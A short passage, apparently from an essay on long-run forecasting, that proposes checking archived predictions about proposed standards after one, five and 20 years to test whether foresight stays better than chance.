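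People who propose a standard usually explain what good they think it will do, so researchers could use the same archives to test foresight by checking how often the effects went in the predicted direction after one, five and 20 years. Someone guessing would have about a 3 per cent chance of getting 60 or more out of 100 predictions right. If accuracy fell towards 50 per cent as the years passed, the third view would look stronger. If it stayed well above 50 per cent after 20 years, people who claim to be clueless about the long run would have to explain why accuracy should fall later.
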